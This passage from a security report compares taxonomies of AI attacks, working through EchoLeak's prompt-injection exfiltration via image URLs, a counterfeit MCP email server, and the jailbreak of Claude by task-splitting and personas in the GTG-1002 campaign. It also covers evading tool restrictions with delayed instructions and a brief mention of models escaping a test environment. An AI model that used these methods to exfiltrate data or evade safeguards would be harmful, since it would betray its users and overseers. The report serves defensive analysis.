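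To get the information out, the attacker instructed the model to include an image in its answer and write the stolen information into the image's web address. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, sending the data in the address towards the attacker's server. This should have failed, because Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers and the page loaded images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past the first protection with a link format that the removal step missed, and the second by routing the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

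Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. Someone did have to ask Copilot a question, which is a normal use of the tool.

Matching each step to MITRE's definitions gives the following table. The last column shows the technique an attacker would use against the office assistant.

| Step in EchoLeak | Tactic | Technique in EchoLeak | Technique against the office assistant |
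|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email that the search will find and the model will obey | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting; LLM Prompt Crafting | The same |
| Send it to an employee | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | The same |
| Get past the filter | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | The same, using hidden text |
| Leave it where the search will find it later | Persistence | RAG Poisoning | The same |
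| Have the model read and obey it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | The same |
| Gather sensitive information | Collection | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
| Send it out | Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Most of the steps fit well. MITRE lists email among the public-facing applications an attacker can use to inject a prompt, and its description of LLM Response Rendering closely matches the image trick. The filter step fits less well. MITRE's examples of obfuscation include tiny lettering, text in the background colour and encoded text, whereas the researchers left their instructions in plain view and relied on their wording. Execution also fits less well, because MITRE defines that tactic as running malicious code, and the attacker's instructions were in ordinary English.

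No entry describes sending the request through an approved Microsoft service. The closest is Serverless, a sub-technique in which the attacker rents small programs from a common cloud provider, partly to get around the same kind of restriction on where a page may load content from. A team that based its detection ideas only on the technique names would probably have missed the use of the Microsoft service. The case study format is useful here because it records what the attackers did in order, including details that don't match any entry.

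### The same attack on the office assistant

The invoice attack on the office assistant follows the same steps as EchoLeak until a search retrieves the planted text. The rest is easier because the assistant has tools. It can find the contract and email it to the attacker, so the attacker doesn't need an image.

That change also gives the last step stronger evidence. Every technique in the EchoLeak column is demonstrated except LLM Prompt Crafting, which is realized. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is also realized, so attackers have already used agents' tools to steal data. The evidence doesn't show that they have carried out this whole chain in a company like the example firm.

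Blocking email to outside addresses would close one route. MITRE lists others, such as creating or changing a document, updating a customer record, and generating an image or video. The office assistant can also fetch web pages, and a web address can hold stolen text, as EchoLeak's image address did. The firm's engineers therefore need to review every tool that can write or send anything and ask where an outsider could read the result. They should also check whether the chat window loads outside images. If it does, the original EchoLeak route may still be open even if the assistant has no email tool.

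An attacker can also defeat a control by delaying an instruction. Some harnesses turn off certain tools while the model is handling untrusted text, a looser form of the rule of thumb about dropping a model's privileges. In Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, a demonstrated technique, the planted text tells the model to wait until the user's next request. If the harness has turned the tools back on by then, the attack goes ahead. To prevent this, the harness must keep the tools off for as long as the untrusted text remains in the conversation. The same applies to anything the assistant has copied from that text into its memory, which could resurface weeks later.

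Human approval for outgoing mail is probably the most practical of MITRE's mitigations here. If 1% of the firm's 100,000 daily requests led to an outside email, employees would have to review 1,000 emails a day, or one per person every two days, which seems bearable. However, attackers can flood an agent with actions that need approval, which MITRE includes under Spamming AI System with Chaff Data. An employee who has approved 30 harmless emails in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

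### Incidents and exercises

MITRE labels each case study as either an incident, which happened to a real victim, or an exercise, which researchers or a red team carried out. A case like EchoLeak belongs with the exercises, because researchers found the flaw and no attacker is known to have used it. Of the 24 case studies numbered CS0042 to CS0065 in the July 2026 file, seven appear to be incidents and 17 exercises.

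The share of case studies that are incidents, about 29%, probably understates how much of the attack activity against AI systems is real, though nobody can tell from the file by how much. The collection includes only reports that reached MITRE and seemed worth writing up. Researchers want to publish, and often have a product or a reputation to promote, while victims usually prefer to say nothing, and some don't know they have been attacked. A firm whose assistant leaked a contract through an image address might never find out, because the employee would have seen a normal answer.

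The file also lacks the figures a team would need to calculate how often a technique succeeds: how many attackers tried it, against how many systems, and over what period. Each case study counts once, whether it describes one victim or thousands. A single real use is enough for a technique to be labeled "realized", so one that a group tried once can have the same label as one that criminals use every day.

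The incidents do show that attackers have the skill and motive to use certain techniques outside a laboratory, which is a good reason to test one's own system against them. The exercises can be just as informative about a particular product. EchoLeak showed that a single email could make a widely used assistant leak internal data, and a firm with a similar design should take that seriously whether or not attackers have exploited the flaw.

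### Failures without an attacker

The main criticism of ATLAS is that it largely omits unintended harm. It doesn't cover the accounting agent's runaway loop, although an attacker who caused the same loop on purpose would be using Agentic Resource Consumption, a form of Cost Harvesting. ATLAS handles invented facts in much the same way. For example, language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, which can waste a programmer's time. In ATLAS, this becomes a threat only when an attacker registers the invented name and publishes malicious code under it.

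ATLAS covers only deliberate attacks, and MITRE has never claimed otherwise. Its full name includes the word "adversarial," and MITRE's fact sheet describes it as a collection of "adversary tactics and techniques" drawn from real attacks and realistic demonstrations. The limit also has a practical argument for it. Techniques are useful to defenders because an attacker has to take certain steps to reach a goal, and each step is a chance to notice the attack, whereas an accident has no goal and no such steps.

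The reply is a fair defence of MITRE, but a firm that uses ATLAS as its only list of AI risks will still miss some. It may well miss many, since more than half of the damaging agent incidents in Cyera's review involved no outside attacker.

The boundary is less strict in practice than the criticism suggests, because some of the mitigations would help with accidents as well as attacks. MITRE recommends training agents to stay within their assigned task, checking a model's claims against trusted sources, and asking for human approval before irreversible actions. Any of these might stop an assistant from deleting mail that the firm has to keep.

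Some technique names also fit agents that go through the steps of a break-in without being told to. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face, and an analyst could reasonably file that under Escape to Host, the technique of breaking out of an isolated environment into the computer that runs it. The name describes what happened on the machines, and the same records would help analysts detect it whether a criminal or a test was behind it. The accounting agent is harder to classify this way because it used only the access its owners had given it, so the firm will have to find a suitable category elsewhere.

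## Other ways of sorting the risks: by weakness, objective, asset and lifecycle stage

Unlike ATLAS, other frameworks sort risks by the weakness in an application, the attacker's objective, the part of the system at risk, or the stage of the system's life at which a weakness arises. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies. The differences between frameworks are easiest to see by classifying one incident under several of them.

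### The counterfeit Postmark server

In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to SC Media, these include email, databases and development environments. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for sending email. The harness contains an MCP client, which gets the list of tools from each server and adds their names and descriptions, but not their code, to the text the model reads. When the model requests a tool call, the client passes the request to the server, which does the work and returns a result.

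Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Its official MCP server was on GitHub, but Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had never published it on npm, the registry where JavaScript developers get packages. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer called "phanpak" uploaded a copy to npm on 15 September 2025 under the name postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, changed one line to blind-copy every email to the developer's own address. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so the assistant and its user saw a working tool.

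The security company Koi discovered the change and estimated that it was stealing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, though it acknowledged that the figure was speculative. Koi assumed that about 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The true number could be far lower, because The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, and a download doesn't show that anyone sent mail through the package.

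Koi also says that developers had come to trust the tool over 15 clean versions. If the dates in The Hacker News are right, all 15 came out within about two days, which is little time to build trust. Using Postmark's name probably helped the attacker more than the package's record did.

Even a short exposure would be serious for the example firm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, dates from 26 September, nine days after the bad version. If the firm's office assistant had sent 1,000 outside emails a day through the counterfeit server, the attacker would have had about 9,000 of them by then. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies already installed.

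### Weaknesses, ranked by OWASP

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation best known for short lists of the most serious weaknesses in web applications. It now publishes two such lists for AI. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* covers applications built on large language models, and its 2026 edition came out in August. The entries below and their earlier positions come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and the examples apply the entries to the office assistant.

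| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | An invoice tells it to forward a contract |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | An answer reveals a colleague's salary |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | It can delete mail, though staff only need summaries |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | The firm installs a tampered email tool |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false examples in its training data |
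| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | One request sets off thousands of paid calls |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | It invents a delivery date and a buyer relies on it |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | A user gets it to reveal its standing instructions |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Its document search returns files the user may not open |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | The chat window loads an image address the model wrote |

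The ranking used to be based on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Prompt injection shows how much this weighting matters. It came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to test, and the low count is weak evidence that defences work. It would also be low if attackers rarely used the method, victims rarely noticed it, or analysts classified the incidents as something else,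 such as recording an injection that leaks a mailbox as information disclosure.

Misinformation had the opposite result, ranking low in the vote and high in the incident data. OWASP believes false output does more damage now that it can trigger a tool call. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that wastes three hours of an engineer's time by reporting a critical flaw that doesn't exist.

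The second list covers agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced its ten entries:

- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack
- ASI02, Tool Misuse
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
- ASI08, Cascading Failures
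- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
- ASI10, Rogue Agents

OWASP applies the first list to models that are components of an application, and the second to models that take actions, use tools and memory, and affect other systems. The office assistant fits both descriptions, so its engineers need both lists.

The counterfeit server belongs under Supply Chain in the first list, with Sensitive Information Disclosure as the result, and under ASI04 in the second. Koi reports in an article republished by Digitpatrox that OWASP's exploit tracker cites the package under ASI04, and the security company Zealynx uses the same category. Excessive Agency would be a poor fit because an email tool has to be able to send email, and the attacker needed no further permission.

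### Attackers' objectives in the NIST and Cisco frameworks

NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2) sorts attacks on generative models by four objectives. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, damage the integrity of its output, compromise privacy, or enable misuse by getting around the restrictions its developers built in. Misuse is the objective least familiar from ordinary security. A user who tricks a model into writing malware gets it to do work its developer meant it to refuse, without stealing or breaking anything.

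Under this scheme, the Postmark case is a privacy compromise, but it fits awkwardly in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning because the attacker exploited nothing about how models learn or respond. A malicious email library in an ordinary program would have stolen mail in the same way. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) classifies the case as CWE-506, embedded malicious code, in MITRE's general list of software weaknesses.

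Cisco's framework is much larger. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It leaves out individual procedures because they are too numerous and change too quickly to list. Separate taxonomies cover 14 kinds of threat to MCP and 22 to the AI supply chain.

Cisco also includes 25 categories of harmful content, which most security frameworks omit. Sixteen concern safety and toxicity, such as harassment, self-harm and terrorism. Four concern integrity, such as false statements and unauthorised medical advice. The other five cover malware, cyber abuse, intellectual property infringement, confidential data and personal data. The argument for including them is that attackers often combine security attacks with harmful content, for instance by using a prompt injection to make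 a company's chatbot produce hate speech. A security team that monitors only for stolen data could miss such an attack.

The combination has a drawback, though. The full list places all 25 content categories as subtechniques under objective OB-015, so "hallucinations" is listed as an attacker's method even though models produce them without any attacker. The 19 objectives are also different kinds of things. Model theft is something an attacker might want, Supply Chain Compromise is a way to gain access, and Multi-Modal Risks describes a kind of input.

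The Postmark package could be filed under several objectives. Its closest match is Malicious Package / Tool Injection, under Supply Chain Compromise (OB-009). But the attacker's aim was to read other people's email, which is nearer to Data Privacy Violations (OB-008) or Surveillance (OB-016). The borrowed name fits Impersonation (OB-003), and the harmful tool fits Tool Poisoning under Action-Space and Integration Abuse (OB-012). Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several objectives, but they give each technique one main objective. An analyst who searches past cases by objective would therefore need to know which one a colleague chose.

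### Layers and assets

MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The security and compliance layer spans the other six. Engineers list the threats to each layer of their own system, then look for attacks that cross layers.

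The counterfeit server could be classified under the agent ecosystem, where agents connect to outside services, or under agent frameworks, which include the software components used to build an agent. The choice affects who looks for the problem. A firm that treats MCP servers as outside services may ask its suppliers for assurances, while one that treats them as components is more likely to inspect the code.

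The AI Defense Matrix starts from what a firm has to protect. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, who created it with Sounil Yu, sets eight classes of asset against the six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework:

- AI-Workload Platforms, such as the servers that run models
- AI Coding and Orchestration Tools, including plugins, harnesses and MCP clients
- AI-Generated Code
- AI Traffic, including MCP connections and the registries that list MCP servers
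- AI Model, including models from outside providers
- Training Data
- Runtime AI Data, such as prompts, retrieved documents and agent memory
- AI Agent Identities, including agents' keys and permissions

That makes 48 cells. A security manager goes through them, writes down what the firm already does in each, and looks at the gaps.

For the Postmark case, the work falls in three rows. The MCP client and its settings belong to orchestration tools, the connection to the server belongs to AI traffic, and the key the server uses to send mail belongs to agent identities. The server program itself is not explicitly listed, although it could count as a plugin. Together, the columns give a fairly complete plan: keep an inventory of servers, approve each new version, check outgoing mail for unexpected recipients, then remove the package and replace any passwords sent by email.

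Zeltser and Yu put assets in the same row when the same team and type of product would protect them. This makes it easy to assign work by row, but the rows depend on how companies organise security. A firm whose network team has no role in AI may find "AI Traffic" an odd category.

### Lifecycle stages

The UK government's risk assessment sorts weaknesses by four phases of a system's lifecycle. DSIT lists 12 in design, 8 in development, 8 in deployment and 4 in maintenance, and labels each as an AI weakness, a software weakness or both. Design includes inadequate threat modelling and unreliable sources of data labels. Development includes prompt injection, listed as inadequate input validation, and an insecure supply chain. Deployment includes model stealing and badly configured cloud services, and maintenance includes delayed security patches.

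The phases indicate when to act. For example, a project manager can check the supply chain before development ends, when replacing a component is still easy. The phases work less well for the Postmark server. A firm that vetted an early version during development would have found nothing wrong, and the harmful version would have arrived as a routine update during maintenance. DSIT recognises that some vulnerabilities span several phases but deliberately leaves this out, because it considers such judgments subjective. It also declines to rank the vulnerabilities, for a similar reason.

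Some of the labels are doubtful even by the assessment's own test. For example, it labels insider threats an AI vulnerability, though employees stole data long before their firms used AI. The assessment draws on literature only up to February 2024, before MCP existed, so readers need to supply their own examples involving agents.

### The Postmark case in seven schemes

| Scheme | Category | What a reader learns | What a reader could miss |
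|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP language-model list | Supply Chain, leading to Sensitive Information Disclosure | The weakness and its result | How the attacker got the package installed |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI04 | The agent's tools were the way in | What the attacker took |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Privacy compromise | The attacker's aim | The model worked normally |
| Cisco | OB-009, with four other possibilities | The false name and the malicious tool | Which objective came first |
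| MAESTRO | Agent ecosystem or agent frameworks | Where outside code joined the system | The theft of email |
| AI Defense Matrix | Orchestration tools, AI traffic and agent identities | Which teams have work to do | What the attacker did |
| UK lifecycle assessment | Insecure AI Supply Chain, in development | When to check suppliers | The harmful update came later |

All seven descriptions are reasonable. They differ in what they record first, and a firm can avoid much of this disagreement by storing the weakness, route, objective, assets and phase as separate fields. Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly separate a risk from the mechanisms that produce it. Leakage of personal data, for instance, is one risk, but a model may cause it by repeating what a user typed, reproducing its training data, or passing one customer's data to another.

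### Are the categories complete, separate and consistent?

A scheme is exhaustive if every incident has a category. The OWASP lists can't be exhaustive because they stop at ten entries, and Chang and colleagues point out that NIST says its terms aren't either. Still, a short list of weaknesses can cover cases that a long list of attacks omits. The runaway accounting agent was not attacked, but it had no limit on how much it could consume. Unbounded Consumption is a sensible category for it because the spending caps OWASP recommends there would have stopped the agent, even though OWASP describes the entry mostly in terms of attackers.

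Cisco makes the strongest claim to completeness. Chang and colleagues compare their Cisco framework with ATLAS, NIST, OWASP and industry guidelines on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven. This is unsurprising, because Cisco chose the dimensions. They also gave ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools in December 2025, but "partial" would have been fairer because MITRE had added techniques for stealing data through agents' tools two months earlier.

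The AI Defense Matrix sorts risks by asset. Nearly any incident in a firm's own AI systems involves one of the matrix's eight assets, but an analyst learns very little about what went wrong from the asset alone.

Every scheme has trouble keeping its categories exclusive, so that each incident fits only one. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits three of the ten entries in OWASP's first list: Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, and Improper Output Handling, which now covers images that a chat window fetches automatically. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the Amazon Q case under Tool Misuse, but Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities would be just as defensible a choice, because the intruder got in by changing the product's source code. Such overlap can badly distort a count of incidents by category, though it does no harm when engineers use the list as a set of reminders.

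Consistency means that different people classify the same incident in the same way. Koi and Zealynx agree about the Postmark server, but both refer to OWASP's own classification, so this isn't independent agreement. A proper test would have two analysts sort the same incidents without consulting each other, and would correct for agreement by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

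Suppose two analysts at the example firm sort 100 incidents and agree on 70. If each files 60 under prompt injection and 40 under other causes, they would agree on about 52 by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If its analysts agree this poorly, the firm shouldn't treat a small rise in prompt injection as strong evidence of a real change.

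Cisco's report also defines some of its codes inconsistently. In the main text, OB-002 means data theft and AITech-1.3 means multi-agent prompt injection, but in the appendix they mean jailbreak and goal manipulation, respectively. Two careful analysts could give an incident the same code and mean different things, so a team that uses these codes should store the name and version with each one.

### Crosswalks

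A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another. An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE and the agentic list. OWASP (2026) has also released a broader crosswalk from its AI guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. With these crosswalks, a firm that has recorded its work under one framework can reuse much of it for an auditor who asks about another.

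Risks matched across frameworks may not be identical. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map leakage of personal data to seven frameworks and grade each match. Four matches are exact, including the one to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and two are close. The match to the EU AI Act is narrow because the relevant article concerns attacks on confidentiality. They argue that mapping the risk once provides evidence for all seven frameworks at the conceptual level, but that claim needs some care for the Act. If the office assistant reveals a salary by accident, the firm has leaked personal data, but no one has attacked it. A test for accidental leaks therefore gives an auditor little evidence of resistance to attackers.

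Crosswalks also go out of date. OWASP names the version of each framework it maps to, which is useful now that MITRE releases ATLAS monthly. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have renamed their category for leaked personal data and widened it to cover all sensitive information, and the old identifier redirects to the new one. The redirect keeps links working, but someone still has to check whether exact matches to the old category also match the new one exactly.

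Crosswalks can cover incidents as well as categories. Claw Times reports that OWASP's review of early 2026 maps eight incidents to both OWASP lists, and Zealynx counts at least eight clear cases of ASI04 in the *MCP Breach Index 2025–2026*. These examples probably help analysts more than definitions, because they show how someone classified a doubtful case. However, each records only one team's choice, and measuring agreement requires classifications from at least two teams.

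### Which scheme for which task

For a design review, the OWASP lists are the best place to start. They are short enough for engineers to discuss in one meeting, and each entry includes mitigations. MAESTRO is a good second step for a system with several agents, because it requires engineers to consider the connections between layers. The lifecycle phases are more useful to the project manager, who can add a check to each phase and repeat the supplier check whenever a package changes.

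Red teams need more detail. An entry such as Prompt Injection names a broad subject to test, while Cisco's subtechniques and the techniques in ATLAS describe specific things to try. Chang and colleagues suggest testing whether different jailbreaks can produce each kind of harmful content. Cisco's five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 content categories make 125 combinations, not counting variations in wording. The example firm could reasonably skip most of them, since an office assistant that writes profanity is a much smaller problem than one that leaks contracts.

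The AI Defense Matrix is useful for budgeting because its cells correspond to teams and products, but not every empty cell is worth paying to fill. The firm didn't train its model, so gaps in the Training Data row may not matter, but a missing inventory of MCP servers clearly does. Vendors also use the matrix to present their products, and a manager should check that a product does something useful in each cell the vendor says it covers.

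Techniques are the most helpful starting point for monitoring, along with the matrix's Detect column, which helps check for assets that nobody watches. An analyst still has to work out what the attack would look like in the records. In the Postmark case, the model's tool call listed certain recipients for an email, and the server sent it to one more. An analytic could compare the recipients in the tool call with those in the email that went out. This comparison doesn't require the attacker's address, so it could also catch other counterfeit servers that add recipients.

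## Classifying attacks carried out with AI

The Postmark attacker stole email by tampering with an AI tool. Other attackers use AI against ordinary networks, and their victims may have no AI. An analyst who investigates such an attack has to decide whether the attacker used a new technique or carried out an old one faster.

### Old technique or new

An attacker who uses a model to write a phishing email still sends it to the same mailbox to get the same password, and it leaves the same entry in the mail server's log. If AI only makes an attack faster or cheaper, the existing technique still describes it and the existing analytics should still work, although the security team may have to deal with more alerts. A separate technique makes sense when the attacker does something different that requires defenders to look for other evidence or take other precautions.

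Speed can matter a lot even when the technique stays the same. Suppose an analyst at the example firm takes 40 minutes to reach an alert about a stolen account. By then, an intruder typing one command every two minutes has run 20, while an agent running one every five seconds has run 480. Both may have used the same techniques, but the agent has probably already stolen the contract.

MITRE organises ATT&CK around behaviour. Techniques describe what attackers do, and separate software entries describe the programs they use. LAMEHUG, the malware that got its Windows commands from a model, has a software entry, but collecting files with those commands is the same technique as collecting them with commands a person wrote. Even so, MITRE has added several entries about AI this year.

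### What MITRE added in 2026

Version 19 of ATT&CK came out on 28 April 2026. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, gives the text of the new entries in its *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. One of them, Generate Content, covers text, audio, images and video that attackers make by hand, buy or produce with AI to deceive people. The entry keeps to the behaviour principle, since a fake job advert belongs there whether a person or an AI wrote it.

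The technique Query Public AI Services is harder to reconcile with that principle. It covers asking a public language model about a target's staff, suppliers or technology. Finding the same facts on websites falls under an older technique, Search Open Websites/Domains, so here the tool affects the classification. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) gives two examples. The North Korean group Kimsuky used language models to identify think tanks and experts to target with phishing, and the Iranian group APT42 used them to find official email addresses and research possible business partners.

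MITRE justifies the entry on the grounds that AI services can gather and analyse public information at scale. However, it acknowledges that preventive controls can't easily stop the technique and that much of the activity takes place where the target can't see it. The entry helps an intelligence analyst describe how Kimsuky works, but it gives the example firm nothing new to monitor.

A third new entry in version 19 covers hiding content in invisible Unicode characters, which take up space in a file but don't appear on screen. Attackers mostly use them to conceal malicious code, but MITRE notes that they can also hide prompt injections in emails and documents, a variation on the invoice attack.

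MITRE lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main changes in its notes for ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a third-party version by Rees, marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new techniques under the Execution tactic, and Anti-Automation Evasion as new under Stealth. In the Japanese news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, 三村 (2026) also lists data theft through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around multi-factor authentication.

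Both releases also added a campaign, which is MITRE's term for a set of related intrusions over a particular period.

| Version | Entry | Type | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Technique | The attacker's research tool |
| 19 | Generate Content (T1683) | Technique | One way of making the content |
| 19 | Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign | Campaign | Carried out most of the operation |
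| 20 | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Technique | The target |
| 20 | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | Technique | The target |
| 20 | Data theft through AI agents | Technique | The route out for stolen data |
| 20 | AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure | Campaign | Helped the attacker |

Most of the AI techniques in version 20 therefore describe attacks on AI systems, which only ATLAS used to cover. An analyst at the example firm can now file the invoice attack under either matrix, and should probably record both identifiers so that a search for either finds the case. The two campaigns describe attacks carried out with AI in more detail than the techniques do.

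### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counts the ways attackers use the company's Claude models. It analyses 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators identified, and that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others in the same period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to show which techniques the user wanted help with.

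The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity, extracted the attacker's methods from it and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. Accounts averaged about 17 observations each, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so an observation seems to mean that one account used one technique, however often it did so. If that is right, an attacker who wrote one phishing email counts the same as one who wrote 10,000.

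Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude for the Develop Capabilities technique, and 560 of those used it to write malware. About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code, 56% to collect data from a computer, and 55% to impair security tools. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

The low figure for lateral movement could have causes other than AI being bad at it. Many attackers write malware and never get into a network, so fewer would need help with the later stages whatever tool they used. Others may have prepared an attack with Claude and then switched to a different model or typed the commands themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the 832 got inside a network.

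The study covers only accounts that one provider caught, so it leaves out attackers who run openly available models on private machines and Claude users whose requests looked innocent enough to escape notice. Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably also favours talkative users and long projects. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one person can open several accounts.

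A firm that wants to compare its own incidents with these figures also needs to account for changes to ATT&CK. In the study, 84.4% of the accounts used Defense Evasion, the most common tactic, but ATT&CK no longer includes it. The technique for impairing defences has also changed, and Hermes Codex, an unofficial guide to version 19, advises teams to move detection rules from the old identifier, T1562, to T1685.

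### The rise in risk scores

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES, which adds signals for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses of AI without becoming more skilled themselves. Some of the changes in technique support this. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists the accounts on a system, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Attackers generally need to be inside a network to do either. Two techniques used earlier in an attack became less common, with capability development falling by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

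But these changes are small compared with the rise of more than 20 percentage points in the share of higher-risk accounts. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common ones hardly changed. Part of the rise could come from how the score is divided into levels. If many accounts scored just below the medium-risk threshold, a small increase in their scores would move a lot of them over it. The average score for each half would show how much this matters, but the study gives only the average for the whole year, 46.8.

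Better detection is another possible cause, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. There were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the first half (33.5 / 66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1 / 43.9). If attackers' behaviour had not changed, Anthropic would have needed to become about 2.5 times better at finding higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole increase. That would be a big improvement in six months, but not impossible for a company that was looking for exactly these users. Some of the rise is probably real, but the 56% figure is a better measure of the accounts Anthropic caught than of attackers in general.

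The evidence on skill is more convincing. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), a reprint of the company's summary, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small gap suggests that a wide range of techniques is now a weak sign of an experienced team, though an analyst might reasonably have relied on it before language models. The correlation between an account's number of techniques and its risk score is also only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

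The product an account used was no better a predictor of its score. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that used only the chat window or the programming interface.

### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign in September 2025, which the company made public that November. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes the group as probably linked to China, with about 30 targets, including technology, financial and chemical companies and government bodies.

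The attackers ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security testing tools. They connected open-source testing tools to Claude Code through MCP servers. To get past Claude's safeguards, they split the attack into small tasks, gave it personas, and worded their prompts carefully.

Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. VentureBeat reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations autonomously. People still chose how to set up the attack.

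The GTG-1002 campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although its technique profile was not exceptional. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median number of techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues infer that lists of techniques don't capture what made this group dangerous. They think the danger came from what they call scaffolding, the harness and tools around the model, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has identifiers for exploiting a server and for stealing its data, but none for an AI agent that does both and chooses the order.

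### Do technique lists miss orchestration?

The comparison shows that the number of techniques is a poor guide to danger, but some specific techniques were associated with higher risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, nearly 10 points above the overall average. Credential dumping and web shells (hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server) were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts.

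GTG-1002's list included exploiting remote services and logging in to other machines over SSH, a standard protocol for remote connections. An analyst who read the list instead of only counting its entries would have recognised a serious intrusion. However, fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote connections such as SSH, so the evidence for any pattern there is limited.

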